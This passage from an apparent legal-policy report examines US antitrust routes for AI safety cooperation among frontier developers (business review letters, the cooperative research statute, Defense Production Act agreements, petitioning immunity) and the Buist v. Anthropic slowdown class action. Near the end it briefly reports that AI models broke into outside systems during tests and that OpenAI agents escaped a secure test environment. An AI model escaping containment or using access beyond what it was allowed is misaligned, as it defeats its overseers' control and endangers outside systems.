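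They judged other agreements under the rule of reason. If the harm was plain from an agreement's terms, they would challenge it without a detailed market analysis unless its benefits outweighed the harm. Otherwise they calculated market shares and asked how far the companies could still compete with one another. This depended partly on who made the venture's decisions and how long the venture lasted. Finally, they weighed the benefits, counting only those that the companies could verify and could not achieve in a less restrictive way.

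The guidelines also had two safety zones, in which the agencies presumed an agreement lawful. According to ITIF, the general zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of each affected market. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes that this zone excluded agreements that were illegal per se or that the agencies would challenge without a detailed market analysis. The four developers, or any two of them, would have had too large a combined market share to qualify.

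The zone for joint research applied if at least three other independent research efforts had the specialized assets and the incentive to do closely similar work. If the four developers had pooled their work on building better models, they would have had difficulty identifying three such rivals. A joint laboratory that studied only how to test models for dangerous capabilities might have qualified, because universities, government institutes and nonprofits such as METR also do that research. But the agencies could have objected that few of these groups have the computing power and access to frontier models needed to do closely similar work.

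### The withdrawal and the search for a replacement

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, about six weeks before the Biden administration ended. According to ITIF, the agencies gave four reasons: the guidelines did not reflect later case law; relied on outdated policy statements and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes; used old analytical methods; and did not address newer developments such as AI and pricing algorithms.

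Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. ICLE quotes Holyoak's warning that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark" and Ferguson's argument that guidance must properly inform the public of the FTC's enforcement position. Both objections could hold even if the old guidance was wrong. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has continued to criticize the decision. Berger quotes him in *DOJ and FTC seek public input for guidance on business collaborations* as saying that the "11th hour" decision "left millions of businesses in the dark".

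ICLE also disputes the complaint about safe harbors. It argues that a safety zone needs no basis in statute because the agencies only use it to tell companies which agreements they will not spend resources investigating. That is a good answer to the complaint, but it also means that a zone offers little protection, since customers can still sue for damages over agreements the agencies choose not to investigate.

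On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. The FTC asked which topics, new technologies and business models, and legal or economic developments the guidance should address. DLA Piper (2026) says comments were originally due on April 24, and Pillsbury reports that the agencies extended the deadline to May 21 to gather more "fulsome input".

ITIF asked the agencies to restore the 20 percent safety zone and consider restoring the presumption for joint research. Drawing on *NCAA v. Alston*, it also asked them to presume some agreements lawful after a brief look, but only where no one has shown market power. ICLE also wants the 20 percent zone restored, and a 25 percent zone for joint research modeled on the EU's. Companies that exceeded the limit because their venture succeeded would have a two-year grace period. None of these proposals would help the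 four developers much, since their combined share exceeds every proposed limit.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, proposed a safe harbor closer to what developers need. It would cover collaboration on AI safety as well as cybersecurity, with no market-share limit. It would include work on even ordinary faults such as hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact in a model's output. However, CEI endorses a proposal by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, to exclude naked agreements on output, restraints unrelated to a venture's legitimate aims and unnecessary exchanges of sensitive information. Under those exclusions, clause B and the redrafted clause A would probably qualify, but clause D as written probably would not.

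In March 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called clear and stable guidance "a critical feature of a vigorous pro-enforcement agenda" (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the guidelines. No draft or final text seems to have appeared by mid-November.

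### Asking an agency in advance

The Justice Department can assess a specific plan in a business review letter, and the FTC can do so in an advisory opinion, so developers do not have to wait for general guidance. The two procedures are similar, but the FTC makes a somewhat firmer promise.

| | Business review letter | Advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Conduct the companies propose but have not begun | Conduct the companies propose, if it raises a substantial or novel question or is of significant public interest |
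| What they file | All relevant facts, every operative document and an account of any oral understandings | The question and all material facts, including the companies' names |
| Deadline for an answer | None | None |
| Effect on the agency | States its present intention, which it may change | The FTC may withdraw its opinion, but will not proceed against past conduct in good-faith reliance on it if the companies disclosed the facts and stop promptly |
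| Effect on courts, states and customers | Not binding | Not binding |

The FTC's staff can also give their own opinion, which the commissioners can override. In its regulation, the Justice Department reserves the right to sue after a favorable letter, but says it has never brought a criminal case against companies that had made full and true disclosure. That record may be the most valuable part of the process for executives who fear prison.

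An ordinary request often takes several months, but the agencies moved faster during the coronavirus pandemic. On March 24, 2020, they promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. On April 4, the Justice Department cleared a plan by five medical distributors to work with the government on supplying protective equipment. AI developers would want a similar promise, since a model may be obsolete by the time they receive a letter that takes eight months.

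Some earlier letters covered arrangements similar to clause A. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, that it would not challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cybersecurity threats. The plan excluded discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. In 2014 the department also approved a platform for sharing information about cyber threats. The redrafted clause A has similar exclusions, so developers could present their request as a modest extension of those letters.

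Clause D is further from the precedents. ICLE describes a July 2020 letter about Avanci, a platform that licenses patents for 5G in vehicles. The department concluded that the platform was "unlikely to harm competition", partly because patent owners could still license their patents separately. A developer bound by clause D, however, could not sell a failed model.

A request also carries risks. The department may say it would challenge the plan, or decline to answer. The companies can withdraw their request, but the department may keep the documents and use them for other government purposes. If the department answers, it publishes both the request and its letter, so customers' lawyers can read them. Developers would therefore be wise to ask about clauses A and B first and raise clause D informally.

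The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts on AI safety agreements. Several favored guidance, and one thought a business review letter "would seem well suited to the issue". Another objected to any guidance that weighed lost competition against safety, because the Supreme Court had arguably ruled that out in *Professional Engineers*. This objection would apply to a letter on clause D unless the department accepted that the clause itself benefits competition. Otherwise, the department could honestly promise only not to sue.

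A favorable letter would still have some effect in court. According to Mondaq, judges may find an agency's view persuasive in suits by states or private parties. A judge who is unsure whether joint testing harms competition would probably give weight to a detailed letter from the agency that prosecutes cartels. The letter would carry less weight if the developers had described their plan too favorably.

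### Woodward's offer of a meeting

On September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei's essay, Stanley Woodward invited frontier developers to bring their concerns to the Justice Department. Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, had taken over the antitrust division in June, according to PYMNTS's *Stanley Woodward Reportedly Assumes Leadership of DOJ Antitrust Division*. He said any laboratory that wanted a meeting would get one, but none had asked. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, adds that the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information to cover threats from AI.

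By October 7 the companies had approached the government for a broad antitrust exemption that, according to Law360, would let them coordinate a slowdown. No request for a business review of an AI safety agreement seems to have become public by mid-November, but one could be pending, since the Justice Department normally publishes requests only when it answers them.

The developers may have had good reasons not to ask for a letter. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the company had been working on AI safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he did not think the three companies needed a waiver to talk about it. If they are confident that their talks are legal, a letter offers them little. It also could not cover past talks, because the department reviews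 only future conduct. If they asked about a slowdown, they may expect the department to refuse.

The FTC looks less welcoming. Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. But he was objecting to exemptions, which an advisory opinion does not grant. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, also opposes an exemption but says the law already permits "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security", as Mondaq reports.

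Developers also have to consider who will be in office when they need the letter. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the antitrust division in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A letter approved by Woodward would remain in force after a change of leadership, but a new head who read the law differently could withdraw it.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

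Congress has given joint research more durable protection. It passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, extended it to joint production in 1993 and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason rather than condemn it per se. They must consider its effects on competition in properly defined markets, including markets for research.

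This protection is automatic. The companies can also limit the damages they might owe by telling the Justice Department and the FTC, within 90 days of signing their agreement, who the members are and what the venture is for. The government then publishes a notice in the Federal Register. Notification does not require anyone's approval, so it is much easier than asking for a business review.

If the developers have notified the antitrust agencies of their venture, a plaintiff who wins recovers only its actual loss, plus interest, costs and legal fees, instead of the usual triple damages. The limit also applies to claims under state antitrust law. A court may order a plaintiff who brings a frivolous suit to pay the developers' legal fees.

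The four developers' best use of the Act would be a joint testing laboratory. The Act's definition of a joint venture includes systematic study, experiments, the testing of engineering techniques, and the exchange of research information. A laboratory that designs tests for dangerous capabilities fits this definition well. The damages limit covers only conduct within the scope of the notice, so the developers should describe the laboratory's work precisely and update the notice when members join or leave.

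However, Congress excluded several kinds of conduct from the definition, which is why Holland & Knight describe the protection as only partial. The exclusions bear on the clauses as follows:

- Companies may not exchange information about costs, sales, prices or marketing unless the venture reasonably requires it. A report under clause A that gave a launch date would be hard to defend.
- They generally may not restrict or require the marketing of their own products. Clause B is partly exposed, because designing tests together is research, but promising to run them before every release sets a condition on sales.
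- They may not restrict a member's other research, or require it to take part in other research, except as needed to protect the venture's secrets. Clause C requires each developer to spend 15 percent of its research compute on safety in its own laboratories, so it seems to fall under this exclusion.
- They may not restrict production outside the venture. Clause D does this if holding back a finished model counts as restricting its production, and in any case it restricts marketing.

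Exclusion from the Act does not make a clause illegal, but a court judges the clause under ordinary antitrust law, with triple damages if the plaintiff wins. The developers should put clauses C and D in a separate contract, or leave them out, so that no one can argue that the whole laboratory lies outside the Act.

The developers could replace clause C with a contribution to the laboratory. If each gave it 3 percent of its research compute, that would support a real joint project, and each developer could still decide how to use the other 97 percent. This would produce less safety work than clause C requires, but all of it would fall within a venture that the Act protects.

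### Protection for standards bodies

In 2004 Congress extended the same advantages (the rule of reason and single damages) to organizations that develop voluntary standards. An organization qualifies only if its procedures are open, balance the interests of different groups, provide due process and an appeal, and require decisions by consensus. It must also notify the agencies. The protection does not cover price fixing or dividing markets.

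A committee of four developers would probably not qualify, because customers, smaller companies and independent researchers would have no say. An established standards body that already admits such groups would be a better place for clause B. The statutory protection also covers checking whether products comply with a standard, so the body could certify models that pass.

The 2004 law does not protect the companies taking part, because Congress excluded them from the definition of a standards organization. The law's limit on damages also does not change the liability of an outside participant who takes part in a violation and whose employer stands to benefit from the standard. In *Hydrolevel*, an executive used an engineering society's committee to discredit a competitor's boiler device. Under the 2004 law, and with the required notice, the society might have owed only single damages, but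 the executive's company would still have faced triple damages.

If the 40 percent developer sent an engineer who rigged a test against the 10 percent developer, the standards body would be better protected than the larger developer. This division of risk is sensible because the larger developer would gain from the rigging. But it means developers cannot make clause B safe for themselves just by moving it to a standards body.

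### An agreement sponsored by the government

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers the strongest protection of the existing routes. The Act dates from 1950 and gives the president powers over industry in the interest of national defense. Under section 708, companies that follow an approved voluntary agreement have a defense to civil and criminal antitrust suits, including suits under similar state laws. The government has to take the lead, and the procedure is demanding:

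1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. The agency that will sponsor the agreement must have rules for developing and carrying it out, made in consultation with the attorney general and the FTC's chairman.
3. A government official chairs the meetings at which the companies and others work out the terms. The agency gives notice of the meetings, keeps a full transcript and generally lets interested people attend.
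4. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary for the national defense. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must also find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve its purpose, and that having no agreement would not achieve it either.
5. The attorney general and the FTC's chairman monitor the agreement, which expires after five years at most unless the government renews it.

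The government has long used such agreements to secure ships for the military. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 to respond to the coronavirus pandemic. It held a public meeting in May on a draft agreement covering the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies. Even in an emergency, the final agreement took about three more months, taking effect on August 17. Companies could then join more specific plans of action for products such as protective equipment.

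For AI, the first obstacle is the meaning of national defense, which Congress defined to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that can attack power grids easily fits that definition, and one that helps build biological weapons probably does too, but one that gives bad medical advice does not.

The FEMA agreement also aimed to produce and distribute more goods, while clause D would keep a product off the market. Section 708 does not plainly rule out an agreement to withhold dangerous products, but an official would have to certify that withholding them helps the national defense. Some officials would presumably argue that it harms the national defense by slowing American developers while foreign ones continue.

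The attorney general would then have to consider, as a court would, whether less restrictive measures would be enough. There would be a reasonable case for a clause that applied only to models that fail a test for attacks on infrastructure and that included a repeat test and a fixed end date. A general limit on the pace of progress would need much stronger evidence. Ferguson's suspicion of exemptions might count against the agreement but would not block it, because the attorney general only has to consult him.

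Once an agreement is in force, a developer using the defense has to prove that it acted within the approved terms, and it loses the defense if it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. If the agreement covers only withholding failed models, four executives who also used the meetings to agree on subscription prices would have no protection for the price agreement. European law would still apply to their companies' sales in Europe.

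### Asking for a law

Competitors' right to lobby together for a law that restricts competition goes back to *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). A group of railroads had run a publicity campaign against truckers, seeking laws and enforcement that would hurt the trucking business. Their publicists made some of the campaign look like the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid this, even if the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it applied the same rule to lobbying of executive officials. Lawyers call this protection Noerr-Pennington immunity.

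The four developers could therefore work together to draft and campaign for a bill requiring every company to follow clauses B, C and D, even if the bill might burden smaller competitors. The main exception is for shams, where companies use the process of petitioning, rather than the law they ask for, to harm a rival. For example, a company might file baseless objections to a competitor's data center only to delay its construction.

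The immunity covers a request to the government but not an agreement to act as though the government had already granted it, so it did not protect the Washington lawyers' boycott.

The immunity for petitioning government does not automatically extend to lobbying a private body. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court rejected the steel companies' argument that they were effectively petitioning government because many states and cities routinely adopted the standards body's electrical code as law. Likewise, AI developers who pack a private committee with their own voters cannot rely on the immunity merely because Congress might later adopt the committee's tests.

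A drafter should also keep lobbying records separate from business discussions, because courts can sometimes admit evidence of lawful petitioning to show the purpose of other conduct. An email saying that a testing law "would finally stop" a smaller rival could not make lobbying for the law illegal, but it might be used against the sender in a case about clause B.

### When an official merely approves

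Support from the White House or a regulator would not give developers immunity, because Congress passed the Sherman Act and an official cannot suspend it by encouraging a violation. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* claimed official support for their buying program, but this defense failed because Congress had provided a formal way to get approval at the time and they had not obtained it.

American car makers began cooperating on pollution controls with official encouragement, but the Justice Department later sued them over it. A developer that had relied on clear official assurances could, at most, cite them to argue that it lacked criminal intent or to ask a prosecutor for leniency.

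Under the state action doctrine, private companies are immune from federal antitrust law if they follow a clearly stated state policy to replace competition with regulation and the state actively supervises them. The Supreme Court set out this test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). A governor's public endorsement of clause D would not meet this test. California would need a statute that clearly contemplated such restraints, and its officials would have to review the developers' decisions and be able to reject them. That arrangement would be close to the legal requirement that Alaga and Schuett listed as one version of their pausing scheme.

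### How each clause fits

None of the five clauses would qualify for the old 20 percent safety zone. Petitioning immunity would protect a joint request to make any of them law, but not the clause itself. The 2015 cybersecurity Act can also protect Clause A when an incident involves hacking. The table compares the remaining routes.

| Clause | Review letter or advisory opinion | Research and Production Act | 2004 protection for standards bodies | Section 708 |
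|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: incident reports | Good prospects if reports omit commercial plans | Covers research information exchanged within a joint venture | None for reports between companies | Possible for threats to infrastructure or homeland security |
| B: common tests | Good prospects if the tests are open and published | Covers designing the tests, but less clearly the duty to run them before release | Covers a qualifying standards body, but not the four developers | Possible for tests of the same threats |
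| C: 15 percent for safety | Uncertain | Probably excluded, unless the compute goes to the joint laboratory | None | Hard to show that a fixed share is necessary |
| D: holding back failed models | Poor prospects as written, better with a narrow list of dangers | Excluded | None for the developers' promise not to sell | Strongest route, if the government will sponsor it |
| E: auditor and penalty | Depends on the clause it enforces | Covers auditing the joint laboratory, but not a penalty for releasing a model | Covers the body's own certification, but not penalties between developers | Possible as part of an approved agreement |

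## Who can sue, and the 2026 class action over a slowdown

A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not stop a developer's customers from suing. Under section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914, a buyer who loses money because of an unlawful agreement can recover three times the loss plus legal fees. No agency has to approve the suit or find a violation first. The fee rule favors plaintiffs because a developer that wins normally still pays its own lawyers. A law firm can therefore afford to sue on behalf of millions of subscribers who each lost a few dollars.

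Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), federal antitrust damages go mainly to people who bought directly from a company in the agreement. A business that pays OpenAI for access to a model qualifies. Someone who uses that business's travel app, which runs on the model, generally does not, even if the business passed the whole loss on to its users. Many states, including California, let such indirect buyers sue under their own antitrust laws.

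A competitor outside the agreement would have more difficulty suing. If clause D kept the four developers' models off the market, a smaller developer would gain customers, but *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977) requires a plaintiff to have been harmed by the loss of competition itself. The smaller developer would have a better claim if the four had used their tests to shut it out.

State attorneys general can also sue without federal permission. A 1976 federal statute lets them claim triple damages for their residents, and they can add claims under state law. In 2019 a group of states sued to block T-Mobile's merger with Sprint, and they continued the lawsuit after the Justice Department approved the merger with conditions. The states lost, but the companies had to defend the merger at a full trial.

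A friendly administration may also leave office before the legal risk ends. Private plaintiffs usually have four years to claim damages, and federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges. If developers ended a joint pause in December 2026, prosecutors appointed by the next president could still charge them.

### What six months of delay could cost

Suppose the four developers in the invented example withhold better models for six months, and a court finds that 50 million subscribers each lost $2 a month. The total loss is $600 million (50 million × $2 × 6), which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. If 6 million of those subscribers lived in California, the state's attorney general could claim $216 million of the $1.8 billion on their behalf. Subscribers could not collect twice for the same loss, but indirect buyers suing under state law could add to the total.

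Each developer would be liable for the full amount of damages, so the developers would not necessarily divide it in proportion to their sales. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a defendant that pays more than its share has no right to contribution, meaning it cannot recover the excess from the others.

Plaintiffs can use this rule to press for early settlements, because courts triple the damages before subtracting what other defendants have paid. If the three larger developers settled for a total of $500 million, the smallest could owe the remaining $1.3 billion of the $1.8 billion in tripled damages. Its share in proportion to sales would be only about $190 million (10/95 of the total). Defendants often reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how they will share a judgment.

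Under the table's assumptions, the three larger developers would settle for a third as much if a statute limited plaintiffs to their actual loss.

| | Triple damages | Single damages |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' loss | $600 million | $600 million |
| Total award | $1.8 billion | $600 million |
| Paid by the three larger developers | $500 million | $167 million |
| Left for the smallest | $1.3 billion | $433 million |

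The National Cooperative Research and Production Act sets such a limit for research ventures that notify the government. The Act could cover a joint testing laboratory, but it does not cover clause D, so a suit over withheld models would still carry the full $1.8 billion risk.

### When prosecutors might bring charges

The Sherman Act is also a criminal statute. An executive who violates it can go to prison for up to ten years, and a company can be fined up to $100 million or, under a separate law, twice the gain or loss from the crime. The Justice Department mostly prosecutes price fixing, bid rigging and market division, often where the companies hid what they did.

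A published safety agreement would make an unattractive criminal case, because prosecutors have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt and the developers could show the jury that they had announced the agreement and their reasons for it. Charges become realistic if executives use safety meetings to fix subscription prices or divide customers. They are also possible if executives secretly agree to delay releases and their emails show they wanted to end a price war.

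Secrecy also gives each member a reason to report the others. The first company to confess to a cartel can usually avoid prosecution. If it also helps the victims, a 2004 statute limits its civil liability to the actual damage from its own sales. For the smallest developer, that would be about $63 million (10/95 of $600 million), compared with as much as $1.8 billion without that limit.

### The subscribers' case in *Buist v. Anthropic*

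On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers filed a suit over an alleged AI slowdown. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, describes their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent individuals in the United States who bought subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini from September 12 onward, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

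What the plaintiffs say about an agreement is an allegation, and no court has found that the companies made one.

The plaintiffs' only claim, under Section 1, is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept that companies may ask the government for AI regulation. They would not oppose a request for an antitrust exemption either, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google e SpaceXAI são processadas por suposto acordo* (2026).

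The plaintiffs do not claim that the danger is invented. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, as saying that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" govern its safety. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their legal argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Justice Stevens reasoned similarly when he ruled against the engineers.

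As Stan points out, the plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Instead, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They rely on his suggestion that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and on Altman's and Musk's endorsements the same day. They also cite Hassabis, who called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. They allege that Altman said two days after the essay that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

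The plaintiffs also allege earlier private contacts. According to Levine, they cite a July statement in which executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They say company representatives have met regularly in a working group since then. They also cite the remark by OpenAI's Chris Lehane that the three companies had been working together for several weeks.

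The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their coordination was legally risky. They argue that Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption shows the companies went ahead anyway. This second inference is weak, because Altman may have believed, as Jonathan Kanter does, that the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety.

The plaintiffs want triple damages, a declaration that the companies broke the law, and an injunction. Arab48 reports that the injunction would forbid joint limits on development pace, computing and training capacity, and release dates, but would leave each company free to adopt its own safety measures. Such an order would prohibit clause D of the four-firm agreement. It might also cover clause C, because reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety limits what is available for other work.

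### SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the case

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator, rather than a court, decides a dispute. Consumer contracts often require arbitration and forbid class actions, so each customer must bring a claim alone. In the example above, one subscriber's loss is $12, or $36 when tripled, which is too little to pay for a lawyer.

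Even a valid arbitration clause might not have fully protected SpaceXAI. If the companies conspired, SpaceXAI would also be liable for losses suffered by subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, who may never have accepted its terms.

The plaintiffs opposed the move on October 27, according to Koenig (2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself.

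A month earlier, another judge in the same district had rejected xAI's demand to arbitrate a dispute over Grok. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) describes a suit by Devin Rose, who says he did not realize that his $30 monthly subscription would renew automatically. Judge Noël Wise found that the sign-up page had not given him reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. Rose opened his account in March 2025, so the ruling may not help subscribers who later saw a clearer page.

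An antitrust claim can avoid arbitration and still be dismissed. Another group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming it had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. In *Buist*, the court seems not to have ruled by mid-November on whether the plaintiffs have alleged a valid claim. It had scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

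### Agreeing with Amodei or with one another

The companies' most obvious defense is that their executives agreed with Amodei's opinion but made no agreement with one another. Section 1 requires a commitment to a common plan, and none of the public replies set a limit or a date.

A recent suit over memory chips is a useful comparison. On November 14, Judge Wise refused to dismiss the suit, which accuses Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of restricting supply, according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). The chip makers said they had acted independently and quoted Posner's remark that competitors in such markets "watch each other like hawks". Wise replied that the allegations were "more akin to hawks flying in formation".

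In that case the plaintiffs alleged simultaneous production cuts, a coordinated move to another type of chip, and a price rise of 171.8 percent in a year. The *Buist* plaintiffs can quote executives calling for coordination, but they have little evidence that the companies have changed what they make. Even evidence of conduct may not be enough, since an appeals court in 2022 upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against the same chip makers.

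The alleged working group is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because rivals that meet regularly in private can exchange promises. But the group may have discussed only testing and security. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs can demand notes and emails from the meetings. An email in which one company offered to delay a model if another did the same would make their case much stronger.

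The plaintiffs have less evidence against SpaceXAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the three companies in both the July statement and Lehane's remark, so the main public evidence that SpaceXAI joined an agreement is Musk's comment that "Dario is right." Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow.

### Putting a price on slower progress

The plaintiffs say their subscription price stayed the same while the product improved more slowly than it would have under competition. They call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge". For example, if a subscription costs $20 a month but a model of the same quality would have sold for $18 in a competitive market, each subscriber has overpaid by $2 a month.

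That theory is reasonable, since companies compete on quality as well as price. But it is much harder to apply than an ordinary overcharge theory, because an economist would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement and how much buyers would have paid for the difference.

Levine reports that the plaintiffs concede another weakness in their case, its timing. Because developers take months to build a model, an agreement made in September would not yet have affected the products on sale. The plaintiffs answer that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models. That argument supports their request for an injunction better than their claim for damages, because section 16 of the Clayton Act allows an injunction against a threatened loss.

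An average loss could also hide large differences among subscribers. If a fifth of them use AI for difficult programming and lose $10 a month, while the rest use it for simple emails and lose nothing, the average is still $2, but 40 million of the 50 million would have no claim. The companies would use such differences to argue against a single class action for all subscribers.

The plaintiffs would not need to prove the exact amount of their damages. In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), the Supreme Court allowed juries in antitrust cases to make a reasonable estimate, because the wrongdoer should not benefit from uncertainty it created. But the plaintiffs would first have to prove that they suffered some loss, even if the agreement is illegal per se.

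### Pauses that had other causes

Even if the plaintiffs prove that progress slowed, each company may have had its own reasons to slow down. TechSpot lists several incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests, including breaches by Gemini at three companies and by Claude models at three organizations. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI had good reason to pause and fix its security regardless of what its rivals did.

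OpenAI's decision to stop some work after a failure of its own weakens one of the plaintiffs' central claims. According to a Russian report, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google и SpaceXAI обвинили в сговоре для замедления развития ИИ* (2026), they argue that no company would have slowed alone, because it would have lost users, revenue, staff and its technological lead. The plaintiffs could reply that a company may pause briefly to repair its security but still refuse a long slowdown unless its rivals join.

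Plaintiffs need not prove that an agreement was the only cause of their loss. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine* (1969), it is enough that the violation was a material cause. The damages should still exclude any loss that would have happened without the agreement. If pauses that companies chose independently caused $1.50 of the $2 monthly loss in the earlier example, the agreement caused only 50 cents, and the tripled award would fall from $1.8 billion to $450 million.

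Developers can prepare for this dispute by recording their own reasons for a pause before they discuss it with competitors. If a board describes a security breach in a memo and orders a halt the next day, the memo would be good evidence of an independent decision, though it would be less convincing if it was written after a call with a rival.

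## Whether legal risk has kept developers from agreeing

A possible $1.8 billion judgment is a good reason not to sign clause D, but something else may have stopped real developers from making such an agreement. They may expect to lose too many customers, doubt that their rivals would keep their word, or see little benefit in waiting.

Suppose the largest of the four developers, with $20 billion in annual sales, is considering a joint six-month delay. It expects to lose $500 million, or 5 percent of its sales over those months, to companies outside the agreement, and it expects lawsuits to cost another $200 million. Its decision depends on how much it thinks the delay is worth, for example in accidents avoided.

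| Value of the delay to the developer | Decision with the legal risk | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Refuse | Refuse |
| $600 million | Refuse | Sign |
| $800 million | Sign | Sign |

The law changes the decision only in the middle row.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a draft agreement that developers dropped on legal advice. None seems to have become public, but we can infer little from this, because American law generally keeps a company's legal advice confidential. The subscribers suing in *Buist* may eventually obtain notes from the companies' meetings, but probably not the lawyers' memos about those meetings.

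If developers cooperated only up to the point where legal risk begins, that would be weaker evidence that the risk had deterred them. This seems to have happened, since OpenAI and Anthropic left unreleased models out of their joint tests, but trade secrecy could also explain that choice. If Congress protected joint tests of unreleased models and developers soon began them, that would suggest legal risk, rather than trade secrecy, had been the main obstacle.

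### Who says the law is in the way

Anthropic raised the issue well before the 2026 calls to slow down. In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, which Felstead quotes, it asked regulators to "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination given current antitrust laws". This is fairly credible evidence of real uncertainty, because guidance on existing law would do little for a company that wanted to escape it.

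The 2026 requests are harder to take at face value. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express, but Law360 reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Companies that want an exemption have an incentive to exaggerate how much they need it. But a company can benefit from an exemption and also sincerely believe it needs one, so Hanley and Rao (2026) go too far when they call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

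Lawyers' accounts mostly describe what a cautious company would do. Felstead plausibly writes that a developer's general counsel would worry about years of lawsuits, but he cites no advice that one actually gave. Holland & Knight also warn about trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders, and an antitrust exemption would not remove any of those risks.

An antitrust expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel thought Congress should not create an exemption, but conceded that the lack of one "risks chilling procompetitive conduct due to fear of legal risk". This is one of the more credible statements of the concern because it comes from an opponent of an exemption. The class action that followed Amodei's essay within a week also shows that the fear of being sued is realistic.

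### Cooperation that went ahead anyway

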